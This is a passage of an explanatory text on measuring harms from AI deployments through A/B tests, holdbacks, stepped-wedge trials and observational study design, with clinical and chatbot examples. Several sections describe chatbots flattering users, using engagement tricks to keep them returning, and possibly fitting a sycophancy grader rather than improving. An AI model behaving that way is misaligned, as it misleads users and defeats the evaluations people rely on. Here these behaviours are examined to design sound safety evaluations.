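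In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used a sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful and felt better afterward than people who used a neutral one. But they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group). They spent as much time with other people as before, so a researcher who measured only that time would have missed the difference in satisfaction.

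Data from a live product provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an AI classifier to find conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Among conversations that users rated, the flagged ones got a thumbs-up more often than average. Users choose whether to leave feedback, and the classifier flags potential harm, not actual harm. Still, a developer who maximized thumbs-up ratings would have some reason to expect more such conversations.

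### Predicting the long term

A company that wants to know about distress after six months may not want to wait that long. The economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed combining many quick measures into a surrogate index. The company first takes past users whose long-term outcomes it already knows and fits a model that predicts those outcomes from the users' early behaviour. It then runs a short experiment, predicts the long-term outcome of each participant, and compares the averages:

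estimated long-term effect = average prediction on the update − average prediction on the old version

In a hypothetical example, an index uses only one measure, whether someone chats late at night more than once in the first week. Among past users, 40 in 10,000 of those who did were in severe distress six months later, compared with 10 in 10,000 of those who didn't. In the experiment, 20% of people on the old version chat late at night that often, and 25% of those on the update do. The predicted rates of distress are therefore 16 and 17.5 per 10,000, an estimated effect of 1.5 extra cases per 10,000.

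The index makes this estimate look precise. With 100,000 users per version, the estimate's 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.4 to 1.6 if the past rates were known exactly. Waiting six months and counting the cases would give an interval from about −2.1 to +5.1. A company that cannot recruit enough users to study a rare harm will therefore be tempted to use the index.

The precision depends on assumptions that the interval does not reflect. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three. The first is that the groups in the experiment do not differ systematically at the start, which randomization ensures. The second is surrogacy, which is Prentice's condition applied to all the quick measures together, along with what the company knew about each user beforehand. It fails if the update also harms people who never chat at night. The third is comparability, which requires the link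 between early behaviour and later outcomes to be the same for past users as for people in the experiment. It fails if past night-time users were mostly people who couldn't sleep, while the update keeps happy people up by entertaining them.

Late-night chatting might also predict distress without causing it. If so, a company that blocked the chatbot after midnight would improve its index without helping anyone. At the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues, an expert gave a similar example. If people who are active on day 7 tend to stay for months, a team could send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise day-7 activity but make it no longer predict how long people stay.

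The method has worked in some commercial settings. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the index with revenue over 18 months, and after the first month the two gave indistinguishable estimates of the effect. But in a 21-month advertising experiment on the music service Pandora, which Sigerson and colleagues cite, methods based on observational data often gave biased estimates of long-term effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. The workshop's experts preferred to learn the link from past experiments, but few platforms have run enough long ones. Teams also tend to stop obviously bad changes early, so companies know least about how well an index predicts the effects of harmful updates.

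### Keeping some users on the old version

A long holdback, in which a random group stays on the old version for months after release, avoids most of these assumptions because the company can directly compare the two groups on the outcome that matters. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, even for checking whether a surrogate works.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) found that early results usually lead to the same decision as later ones. In 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the decision a team would have made after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The paper argues that running more tests quickly is worth more than the extra reliability of long ones. That makes sense for a company improving its product, since a small mistake in one test does little harm. It is less reassuring for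 safety, because two months is short and the "long-term outcomes" in this research are mostly business outcomes, such as how many people still use the product.

The exceptions matter more for chatbots, because reversals were more common when companies changed the quality of what people saw. Facebook once stopped using some quality measures, including one against clickbait, to rank posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube did the opposite and demoted "trashy" videos. People watched 0.5% less after three weeks, but after three months they watched more than a holdback group did. A more flattering chatbot seems closer to clickbait than to a new page layout, so a company should be wary of judging it on a week of data.

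In these cases, people eventually stopped using the worse product, but that took up to two years. If a harmful chatbot makes its users dependent on it, they may never leave.

A very large company needs to hold back only a small share of its users from an update to measure harm. When nearly everyone has the update, almost all the uncertainty comes from the smaller, held-back group. If the usual rate of distress is 10 cases per 10,000 users, detecting 1 extra case per 10,000 takes about 800,000 held-back users, which is one in a thousand for a company with 800 million users. An even split would take about 1.6 million users on each version.

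The main drawback is that everyone outside the holdback group has the update while the company waits. Developers also keep releasing new versions, so after six months the holdback measures the combined effect of several updates. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an open problem, and it is harder for a language model than for a website because developers merge many changes into one model, as OpenAI did in April 2025. The company could repeat the comparison for each major release, but it would have to keep several old models running.

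### Whether A/B tests reward keeping people hooked

A/B testing can push chatbots towards retaining users even if nobody intends it. A developer makes many versions of a model, with small differences that nobody fully planned, and keeps the ones that people return to. People can return to a version because it is more helpful, but also because it flatters them, ends each answer with another question, or never admits ignorance, since a user who hears "I don't know" may try a competitor. These tricks are often easier than making a model more helpful, so they could accumulate over many releases.

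Meta's research shows how much weight a company can give to engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes week-long A/B tests of its social chat models in which the main measures of success were how many people engaged and how much. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a user would return within six hours, and used it to score models that no user had yet tried. Across 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, the score never predicted a clear rise in engagement where the live test found a significant fall, or the reverse.

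With a score like Meta's, a company can select for engagement among far more versions than it could test on users. This weakens a common reply to the worry about A/B tests, that each test only approves or rejects a version and so can't shape a model much. The Meta researchers validated their score against engagement, not well-being, and still treat randomized experiments as the evidence for a launch.

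In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users did what they came for. It still tracks how regularly they come back, which it treats as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, but users were also more likely to return to HH, so a rise in daily use is weak evidence that an update has helped them.

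A more promising reply is that companies can measure better outcomes. Three months after the rollback, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that in early A/B tests, sycophancy was less prevalent with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. *Position* (2026) proposes that developers also use established questionnaires to ask willing users how they are doing days or weeks after a conversation. It suggests that the answers could help train models once researchers have validated them.

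Better metrics would have caught the problem with HH, but they are not enough. OpenAI added a measure of sycophancy only after sycophancy had caused a scandal, and the next problem may be one that this measure misses. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to score low on sycophancy. If a similar grader judged the live conversations, part of the measured improvement may come from GPT-5 fitting the grader's criteria rather than being less sycophantic, a flaw similar to that of the thumbs-up ratings.

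A bad result on a measure of harm also has to be enough to stop a launch when engagement looks good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that Altman asked staff in December to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". They write that training on such signals had greatly increased daily use, and that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of that training.

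The standard of evidence can also differ between benefits and harms. After the month-long trial by MIT and OpenAI, safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT nudge people to take breaks during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea stalled for months. Their doubts were reasonable, but a reminder to take a break does little harm if the study is wrong.

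### What a safety test could count

A test of whether the warmer update causes distress could use surveys, conversations flagged by a classifier, or health records, but none of these is accurate enough to use without correction.

Surveys can cover things that happen away from the chatbot, such as sleep and friendships. In an A/B test, users don't know which version they have, which limits demand effects. The company should send the survey on a fixed date to a random sample from each group, including people who have stopped using the chatbot. If it asks at the end of a conversation, it may measure only the brief good mood that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

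The main problem with surveys is that people in a bad state may be less likely to answer. Suppose 10% of people using the old version and 12% of those using the update are in a bad state, and that 30% of people in a bad state reply, compared with 50% of everyone else. The survey would then show 6.3% and 7.6%, a difference of 1.3 points instead of 2. Nonresponse can therefore hide about a third of the harm even when these response rates are the same for both versions. General questionnaires about life satisfaction may also miss a crisis that affects one person in 10,000.

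Classifiers can search every conversation, which makes them the most practical way to count rare events. Besides raising false alarms, they can detect different shares of the real cases on each version, because an update changes how people talk. In this invented example with a million users per version, people describe their distress less explicitly to the warmer chatbot:

| | Old version | Update |
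|---|---|---|
| Users in severe distress | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Share the classifier detects | 80% | 60% |
| Users flagged | 800 | 720 |

Distress rises by 20%, but the number of flagged users falls by 10%. The error could also go the other way. If a warmer chatbot encouraged people to confide in it, the classifier would find more cases without any increase in distress. Human reviewers can estimate the detection rate for each version by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations, but they would have to check about 200,000 users of the update to find 100 missed cases.

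Companies also need to distinguish classifiers that detect distressed users from those that detect bad replies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards for sensitive conversations. That is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how many fewer people came to harm.

Linked health records capture events such as emergency visits and deaths, even if the person has stopped using the chatbot. They are the best of the three for the most serious harms. Detecting a 10% rise in suicides would take about 5.6 million held-back users for a year, compared with 11 million per version in an evenly split experiment. The company would need permission to match accounts to records, and people who agree to that may differ from those who don't. Failed matches also hide harm. If a fifth of events in both groups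 go unmatched, the measured difference in risk shrinks by a fifth, and the company should tighten its margin accordingly.

Records of treatment also depend on whether people seek help. In the Mexican trial, women with the mental health app were more likely to see a therapist, even though their mental health had improved. A chatbot that persuades people in crisis to go to hospital could raise emergency visits while saving lives, so evaluators should count deaths or serious injuries as well as visits.

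## Staged rollouts and stepped-wedge designs

A company can randomize individual chatbot accounts, but a hospital that installs an AI warning system usually has to switch it on for a whole ward at once, because the nurses share patients and screens. Organizations therefore often release AI systems to one group after another. The term "staged rollout" covers three such practices, which produce very different evidence.

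The first is a gradual release, in which a company gives a new version to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and stops if crashes or complaints jump. This catches sudden, obvious failures but usually misses a modest rise in a rare harm. Suppose 1% of 800 million users get the warmer chatbot, and it raises their 30-day risk of severe distress from 10 to 11 per 10,000. Even if the company could count every case on the day it happened, it would see about 293 a day instead of 267, and the daily count typically varies by about 16 by chance. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update reached everyone in about a day, which left almost no time to notice even a large effect.

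Other organizations leave enough time between stages to compare early and late groups, but choose the early groups for convenience. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, piloted an AI warning system at its academic medical centre before extending it to its other ten hospitals, according to *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* (Becker's Hospital Review). An academic hospital may have sicker patients and more specialists than the others, so a difference in deaths between them might not be caused by the software.

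In a stepped-wedge design, every group starts on the old system, and groups switch to the new one in random order until all have it. Early and late groups therefore differ only by chance at the start. If a company can randomly pick individual accounts for each stage, it should do that instead, which makes the rollout an ordinary A/B test with a growing share of users on the update. The one requirement is to compare the versions within each stage, because pooling the stages would mix the update's effect with changes over time.

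### How a falling trend hides harm

In the invented example below, four clinics adopt, in random order, an AI tool that drafts prescriptions. The cells show serious prescribing errors per 10,000 visits.

| Clinic | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | old: 60 | AI: 58 | AI: 52 | AI: 46 | AI: 40 |
| B | old: 50 | old: 44 | AI: 42 | AI: 36 | AI: 30 |
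| C | old: 40 | old: 34 | old: 28 | AI: 26 | AI: 20 |
| D | old: 70 | old: 64 | old: 58 | old: 52 | AI: 50 |

The tool causes errors, but comparing each clinic before and after it switched makes the tool seem to prevent them. Errors were already falling by 6 per period at every clinic, perhaps because of a new training course, and the tool raised each period's count by 4. Average errors therefore still dropped by 11 at all four clinics after the switch. Clinic A went from 60 to 49, and Clinic D from 61 to 50.

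Between periods 1 and 2, errors fell by 2 in Clinic A, which had switched, but by 6 in the three clinics that had not. When Clinic B switched a period later, its errors also fell by 2, while those in C and D, which still had not switched, fell by 6. Each comparison gives an effect of +4 errors.

The usual statistical model for this design, which Hussey and Hughes published in 2007, combines all these comparisons:

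outcome = group effect + period effect + treatment effect × (1 with the new system, 0 without) + error

The group effect is a clinic's usual level, and the period effect is the change that all clinics share in a given period. For Clinic B in period 3, the model gives 50 − 12 + 4 = 42. A before-and-after comparison leaves out the period effect, so its estimate of the tool's effect includes the whole decline.

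The model assumes that each period shifts every clinic by the same amount. If one clinic has its own trend, random ordering makes it as likely to switch early as late, so the estimate is right on average but can be far off in a single study with few clinics. The example also leaves out chance variation. With 10,000 visits in each cell, a count of 50 would typically vary by about 7, so a study of four clinics of that size could not reliably detect an effect of 4.

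An organization with no comparison group can improve on a simple before-and-after comparison by projecting the earlier trend forward and comparing the results with that projection. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (Wilder and Zhou, 2025) recommends this method, called interrupted time series. In Clinic D, errors fell by 6 per period from 70 to 52, so the projection for period 5 is 46. The clinic recorded 50, so the estimated effect is again +4. This estimate is valid only if the trend would have continued without the new system. The method can't be used for Clinic A, which has only one period on the old system and therefore no trend to project. Wilder and Zhou want researchers to report at least the trend before launch and any change in who was served.

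Callahan (2026) reports that in the New Jersey rollout, the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% before the warning system to 18.6% after it, across 23,132 patients. Those figures imply a 24% fall in the odds of death, but the fall was 18% after the researchers adjusted for patients' risk, so a change in the mix of patients seems to explain part of the improvement. That adjustment does not remove the effect of other changes over the same years, such as better staffing. The hospitals also trained staff and set up automatic calls to emergency teams, and Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* credits the whole combination. The estimand is therefore the effect of the whole programme, which another hospital would not get by buying the software alone.

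A different warning system has stronger evidence. NEJM Journal Watch summarizes a trial that randomized 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. The death rate was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in units without it. Because both groups were in the same trial, a general improvement in hospital care could not have caused that gap.

### Two studies at Penda Health

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, tested a tool called AI Consult twice in 2025. It uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit and displays a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red signal but can ignore the advice. Penda introduced the tool in stages, but neither study was a stepped wedge, because each clinician stayed in the same group throughout.

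*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the first study, which OpenAI funded and helped to analyse. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Some left before the rollout began, so 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. Together they handled 39,849 visits over 11 weeks. Doctors then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

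Patients' own reports did not differ significantly between the two groups. About a week after their visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. The raters judged written notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may be in the documentation rather than the care.

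A second study followed patients more closely. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomized 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics and analysed 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering a missed diagnosis. Independent doctors judged each case. The notes again improved, but treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not.

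After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the trial did not balance the groups within each clinic. At one clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 329 trial patients and those without it saw 24. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. If some clinics have sicker patients, such an uneven split distorts the raw comparison.

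The choice of analysis would have mattered for a safety claim. The adjusted interval runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, so the tool would have passed a margin of 5 extra failures per 1,000. It would have failed on the raw comparison, where the interval, widened to allow for patients sharing clinicians, runs from about 6 fewer to 9 more. The adjusted analysis is better, but the researchers had set no margin. They call the tool safe in the abstract but warn in the discussion that finding no difference isn't evidence of "safety equivalence". They are right to warn of this, especially for the worst outcomes. There were 14 deaths or hospital admissions among patients whose clinician had the tool and 17 among the others, but the interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data don't rule out the tool nearly doubling the odds.

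### Why patients in the same clinic count for less

Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, because they share that clinician's habits and often a neighbourhood. A hundred patients of one clinician therefore carry less information than one patient from each of a hundred clinicians. When researchers randomize whole groups, which statisticians call clusters, they have to multiply the usual sample size by the design effect:

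design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per cluster, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. Agweyu and colleagues planned for 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.006. Their planned 9,000 patients would therefore give about the same statistical precision as 6,000 independent patients.

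If they had randomized the 16 clinics instead, with the same ρ, each cluster would have had about 560 patients and the design effect would have been about 4.2. The 9,000 patients would then have given about as much precision as 2,200 independent patients. Adding patients at the same clinics would barely have helped, since 16 clinics with that ρ can never give more precision than about 2,800 independent patients. Researchers who need more precision have to add clusters.

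The design effect can be large for chatbots even when ρ is tiny. Suppose a company releases its update country by country, and the rate of severe distress averages 10 cases per 10,000 users, typically varying by 1 case per 10,000 between countries. Then ρ is only 0.00001, but with a million users per country the design effect is 11. A side-by-side comparison of countries would need about 18 million users in 18 countries on each version, compared with 1.6 million users on each version if accounts were randomized. A stepped wedge needs fewer users than the side-by-side comparison because it also compares each country with itself before and after the update.

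Randomization also provides weaker evidence when there are few clusters. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* is the protocol for a stepped-wedge trial in four South Korean hospitals, which finished recruiting in March 2026. Four hospitals can switch to the system in at most 24 orders. A test that relies only on the random order therefore cannot produce a p-value below 1 in 24, or about 4%, however many patients the hospitals treat. Any smaller p-value depends on the assumptions of a statistical model.

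### A stepped-wedge trial of an AI scribe

UW Health, a hospital system in Wisconsin, ran a stepped-wedge trial of software that listens to appointments and drafts the notes. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* explains that giving the software to all practitioners at once was impractical. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that the team randomized 66 practitioners individually to three waves and used a Hussey and Hughes-type model with a separate starting level for each practitioner.

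That starting level mattered because practitioners in the third wave averaged 2.74 on a burnout scale from 1 to 5 before the trial, compared with 2.36 in the first. Gaps like this arise easily by chance with about 22 people per wave. The team expected a correlation of 0.65 between a practitioner's answers at different times. Correlation makes side-by-side comparisons of clusters require more participants, but it helps here because comparing people with themselves removes much of the noise.

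*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that the software lowered burnout by 0.44 points and saved 0.36 hours of documentation a day over 24 weeks. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points with a p-value of 0.04, which was not significant because the trial had two main outcomes and set the threshold for each at 0.025 instead of the usual 0.05. The practitioners had volunteered and knew when they had the software, so some of the change in burnout may be a demand effect. The main outcomes concerned practitioners, so the trial provides little evidence about whether errors in the drafted notes harm patients.

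The vendor could change the software at any time, so the team also checked usage data every two weeks and investigated any sudden shifts. A gradual release needs similar monitoring, but here it ran alongside a randomized comparison.

*Improving In-person Interpreter Utilization in Complex Care* (2026) reports a less informative stepped-wedge trial. It tested whether an AI system increased the use of in-person interpreters among hospital patients who have complex needs and prefer a language other than English. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.81 to 1.29, so the system may have lowered the odds by 19% or raised them by 29%. The researchers see a case for a larger trial.

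### Effects that grow with exposure

At Penda, AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 4.3% in the first month (95% confidence interval from a 3.0% increase to an 11.1% reduction) and by 12.7% in the next seven weeks. Practice with the tool may explain part of this improvement. But Penda had also made the software faster, started coaching clinicians and begun showing them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues, so the later figure reflects the combined effect of AI Consult and these changes.

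Harm can grow as well, for instance if clinicians gradually stop checking the AI's work. The standard regression handles this badly because it assumes that the effect is constant. Suppose the prescribing tool in the four-clinic example adds 4 errors per 10,000 visits in a clinic's first period with it, 8 in the second, 12 in the third and 16 in the fourth. Averaged over all the periods in which clinics had the tool, the increase is 8. If the model gives each clinic its own fixed level, its estimate for this schedule works out as

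1.0 × first-period effect + 0.3 × second − 0.1 × third − 0.2 × fourth

or 4 + 2.4 − 1.2 − 3.2 = 2. That is smaller than the harm in any clinic in any period.

The negative weights arise because the regression compares clinics that are just switching with clinics that already have the tool. When Clinic D switches in period 5, the tool adds 4 errors there. But the growing harm also adds 4 errors in each of the other clinics, so the regression treats the increase as a change common to all clinics, and D's switch looks harmless. A longer delay before the harm appears can make the estimate negative. If the tool did no harm for two periods and then added 10 errors in the third and 20 in the fourth, the regression would give −5, and a harmful tool would appear to protect patients.

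Economists faced the same problem when they studied laws that states adopted in different years. Their basic tool is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the adopting group. Callaway and Sant'Anna's 2021 version compares each adopting group only with groups that have not adopted yet. It estimates a separate effect for each adoption date and length of exposure, then averages these effects using weights the researcher chooses openly. In the example, the change in Clinic A from period 1 to period 4, minus the change in Clinic D, correctly gives the third-period effect of 12.

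This remedy uses fewer comparisons, so its confidence intervals are usually wider. It also cannot estimate the fourth-period effect, because every clinic has the tool by then, leaving no comparison group. UW Health's team tested whether the scribe's effect changed over time and found no clear sign that it did, but with 66 people the trial could have missed a moderate change.

These newer methods matter even more when the order of adoption is not random. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant to different agents at different times. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats. Using estimators designed for staggered adoption, the researchers found that it raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15% on average. Most of the gain appeared in the first month and then persisted.

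Since the order was not random, the result depends on the assumption that agents who got the assistant early would otherwise have followed the same trend as those still waiting. The researchers checked that the early agents had not already been improving faster than the others. This makes the assumption more believable, but it can't rule out another change that happened just as an agent got access, such as a new manager. The least experienced agents became faster and better, while the most skilled gained a little speed and lost a little quality. A company that cared about customers with difficult problems, who may depend on its best agents, would need to examine that loss of quality separately.

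### Whether everyone should get the system in the end

Researchers often justify a stepped wedge by saying that every group eventually gets the tool. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, the protocol for a trial across Brazilian cities, argues that this makes a study more acceptable where earlier evidence suggests a benefit. It also helps with recruitment, since a clinic is more likely to join if it knows it will get the tool.

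A stepped-wedge design promises the system to every clinic, which presumes that it works and is hard to defend unless the benefit is already well established. But in that case, it is also hard to defend making the last clinic wait. The earlier evidence is often about accuracy, which does not establish that patients do better, as the chatbot trial with medical scenarios showed. The South Korean protocol, for example, cites studies in which its system predicted deterioration better than older methods, but only a nonrandomized study suggesting that patients benefited.

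Organizations can quickly come to presume a benefit. After the first Penda study, Korom told TIME, "We probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this." The later trial found better notes but no significant reduction in treatment failure. He may still be right, since the trial could not exclude a modest benefit. But if Penda had acted on his view by giving the tool to all its clinicians, nobody could have run the trial.

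The objection is weaker when the organization would have released the system anyway, as at UW Health, which had bought its licences for clinical use regardless of the trial. A stepped wedge also doesn't have to expose more people during the study than a side-by-side trial does. In the four-clinic table, clinics use the tool for 10 of the 20 clinic-periods, the same as if two clinics had it throughout and two never did. But the side-by-side trial still has two unexposed clinics at the end, which protects their patients if the tool turns out to be harmful and lets researchers look for slower effects. Researchers should therefore promise the system to the last groups only if the results support it.

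### A stopping rule that makes a rollout count

That condition has to be in writing before the first group switches. The organization names the harm, the comparator and the margin, and it decides how many groups will stay on the old system until the evidence is in. At the end of each stage, it estimates the increase in harm by comparing groups that have switched with groups that have not. It then acts on the confidence interval:

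| Confidence interval for the increase in harm | Action |
|---|---|
| Entirely above the margin | Return every group to the old system |
| Contains the margin and is entirely above zero | Pause, with no further groups switching |
| Contains both the margin and zero | Continue on schedule, but keep the reserved groups on the old system |
| Entirely below the margin | Allow the reserved groups to switch |

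The third row is a compromise. Early stages rarely include enough people to show that a system is safe, so requiring proof before every stage would stop most rollouts at the first one. Keeping some groups in reserve lets the organization collect data without exposing everyone. It should reserve several groups, because with only one, a local flu outbreak could be mistaken for an effect of the system.

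Since the organization checks the results after every stage, it needs confidence intervals that account for repeated checks, such as the confidence sequences used in A/B tests. Each stage also has to last long enough for the harm to occur and be recorded. Testing a claim about distress over 30 days requires stages of more than 30 days, and testing one about lost skills may require a year. Someone without a stake in the launch should apply the rule, because they will be under less pressure to reinterpret it.

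In Agweyu and colleagues' trial, an independent safety board that could recommend stopping the trial held its first review after 1,000 patients. At a failure rate of 2%, that meant about 10 failures in each group. The review would have had a good chance of detecting an increase only if the tool had more than doubled the failure rate. Such an early review can catch a disaster, but passing it does not justify releasing the tool to everyone else.

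If the planned stages end while the interval still contains the margin, the organization can run the comparison longer or add more groups. If it finishes the release anyway, it should not call the system safe.

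## Observational studies designed as target trials

Some questions about AI systems need answers before a randomized trial can be done. Millions of people already use companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or romantic partner, and a regulator may want to know whether these chatbots make people lonelier. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports no overall effect on loneliness in a trial where 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. A researcher who wants to know the effect over six months but can't randomize anyone has to do an observational study, comparing people who chose for themselves whether to use a companion.

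Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, set out a way to design an observational study. The researcher first writes the protocol for the randomized trial she would run if she could, called the target trial, and then finds the closest match for each part of the protocol in her data. If the emulation succeeds, it gives the same result the target trial would have given, apart from chance.

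### Writing the protocol first

Suppose 50,000 adults answer a monthly survey that includes a loneliness score from 0 to 100, and let researchers link their answers to usage logs from companion chatbot makers. The researchers want to know whether starting to use a companion chatbot raises loneliness over six months. The table lists the seven parts of the protocol for this invented study.

| Part | Target trial | Emulation with surveys and logs |
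|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults who have not used a companion in the past six months | Panel members whose logs show no use in the past six months |
| Treatment strategies | Start using a companion this week, or don't | First log entry this week, or none |
| Assignment | Chance decides, and participants know their group | People decide, and researchers adjust for earlier answers that predict both starting and later loneliness |
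| Start of follow-up | The week of randomization | The week in which an eligible person starts or doesn't |
| Outcome | Loneliness score six months later | The same score, including for people who have quit |
| Causal contrast | Effect of being assigned to start, and effect of starting and continuing | Effect of starting, whatever happens later, and effect of starting and continuing |
| Analysis | Difference in average scores, adjusted for dropout | The same, also adjusted for differences between people who start and people who don't |

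A researcher who fills in the middle column first will notice if a question doesn't correspond to any possible trial. For example, "Are companion users lonelier than other people?" doesn't, because nobody could randomly assign people to have been users for the past two years.

The eligibility rule can use only what the researchers would have known at the start. No trial could apply a rule such as "include everyone who used the companion at least once during the six months" on the day of randomization, because it depends on what happens later. Someone eligible in one week will usually be eligible in the next. Researchers can pick one of her eligible weeks as her starting point, or emulate a new trial every week and include her in each one for which she is eligible. The second option uses more of the data, but the confidence intervals must account for the same person appearing many times.

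Assignment is the hardest part to emulate, because lonely people seek out chatbots. This is reverse causation, in which the outcome leads to the exposure. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 eligible people are lonely at the start, and 20% of them start using a companion, compared with 5% of the other 9,000. Suppose also that the companion has no effect, and that six months later the initially lonely people average 60 on a loneliness scale and the others average 30. The 650 starters would still average 39.2 and the non-starters 32.6, because 31% of the starters were lonely at the start, compared with 9% of the non-starters.

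Inverse probability weighting removes this gap. The researchers weight each person by 1 divided by the probability of the choice that person made. A lonely starter counts as 1/0.20 = 5 people and any other starter as 1/0.05 = 20. After weighting, the 650 starters represent 1,000 lonely people and 9,000 others, as in the whole group, and so do the non-starters. Both groups now average 33.

To estimate the effect of starting and continuing to use an AI companion, researchers stop following people when they quit. They also have to give more weight to similar people who kept using it. Otherwise, if lonely people are more likely to quit, the companion will seem to make its users less lonely.

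### Immortal time

Hernán, Sauer and colleagues (2016) explain in *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries* that an emulation can fail even when researchers have measured every confounder. One common mistake is to sort people into groups by what they did after follow-up began.

Suppose 10,000 people start using an AI companion that has no effect, and 10,000 similar people don't. The outcome is a first episode of severe loneliness. In each group, 100 people a month have one, and their follow-up ends when they do. The researchers want to study committed users, so they count someone as a user only after three months of use.

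| How researchers treat starters with an episode in the first three months | Risk among users | Risk among non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as users | 600 of 10,000 (6.0%) | 600 of 10,000 (6.0%) |
| Exclude them | 300 of 9,700 (3.1%) | 600 of 10,000 (6.0%) |
| Count them as non-users | 300 of 9,700 (3.1%) | 900 of 10,300 (8.7%) |

Only the first row is correct. In the other two, no user can have an episode in the first three months, because anyone who did would not have qualified as a user. Epidemiologists call this period immortal time, after studies of death in which patients had to survive the period to count as treated. This period makes a companion with no effect seem to halve the risk of severe loneliness. If the researchers excluded the early cases, a companion that raised the risk by half would also look protective, with 450 episodes among 9,550 users (4.7%).

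The remedy is to sort people by what they do at the start and keep them in that group. This gets harder when a strategy allows some delay, such as "start within a month". A woman who starts on day 20 has followed both strategies until then. If she instead has an episode on day 10 and never starts, counting her as a non-user would bring the immortal time back. Hernán and colleagues recommend making two copies of each person, one for each strategy, and dropping a copy once the person's behaviour no longer fits that copy's strategy. Her episode on day 10 then counts in both groups. The remaining copies are no longer typical, so the researchers also have to weight them.

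### Users who have already quit

A survey that compares current users with non-users has a related flaw, because it leaves people who quit out of the user group. Suppose 10% of people would be severely lonely without a companion, and using one raises this to 14%. Of 10,000 people who start, 1,400 become or remain severely lonely. Half of these 1,400 quit, as do a tenth of the others, which leaves 8,440 current users. Of these, 700 are severely lonely, or 8.3%. The users look better off than people who have never had a companion, although the companion made 400 people severely lonely. If the survey also counted the people who had quit as non-users, the companion would look even better.

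A company's own user survey usually has this flaw, because it reaches only people who still have an account.

When most people in the data already use a product, Hernán and colleagues suggest emulating a trial in which current users either stop or continue. Deactivation experiments make the same comparison with real randomization. For a parent deciding whether a teenager should start using the product, the trial to emulate is still one that compares starting with not starting.

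### How hormone therapy misled researchers

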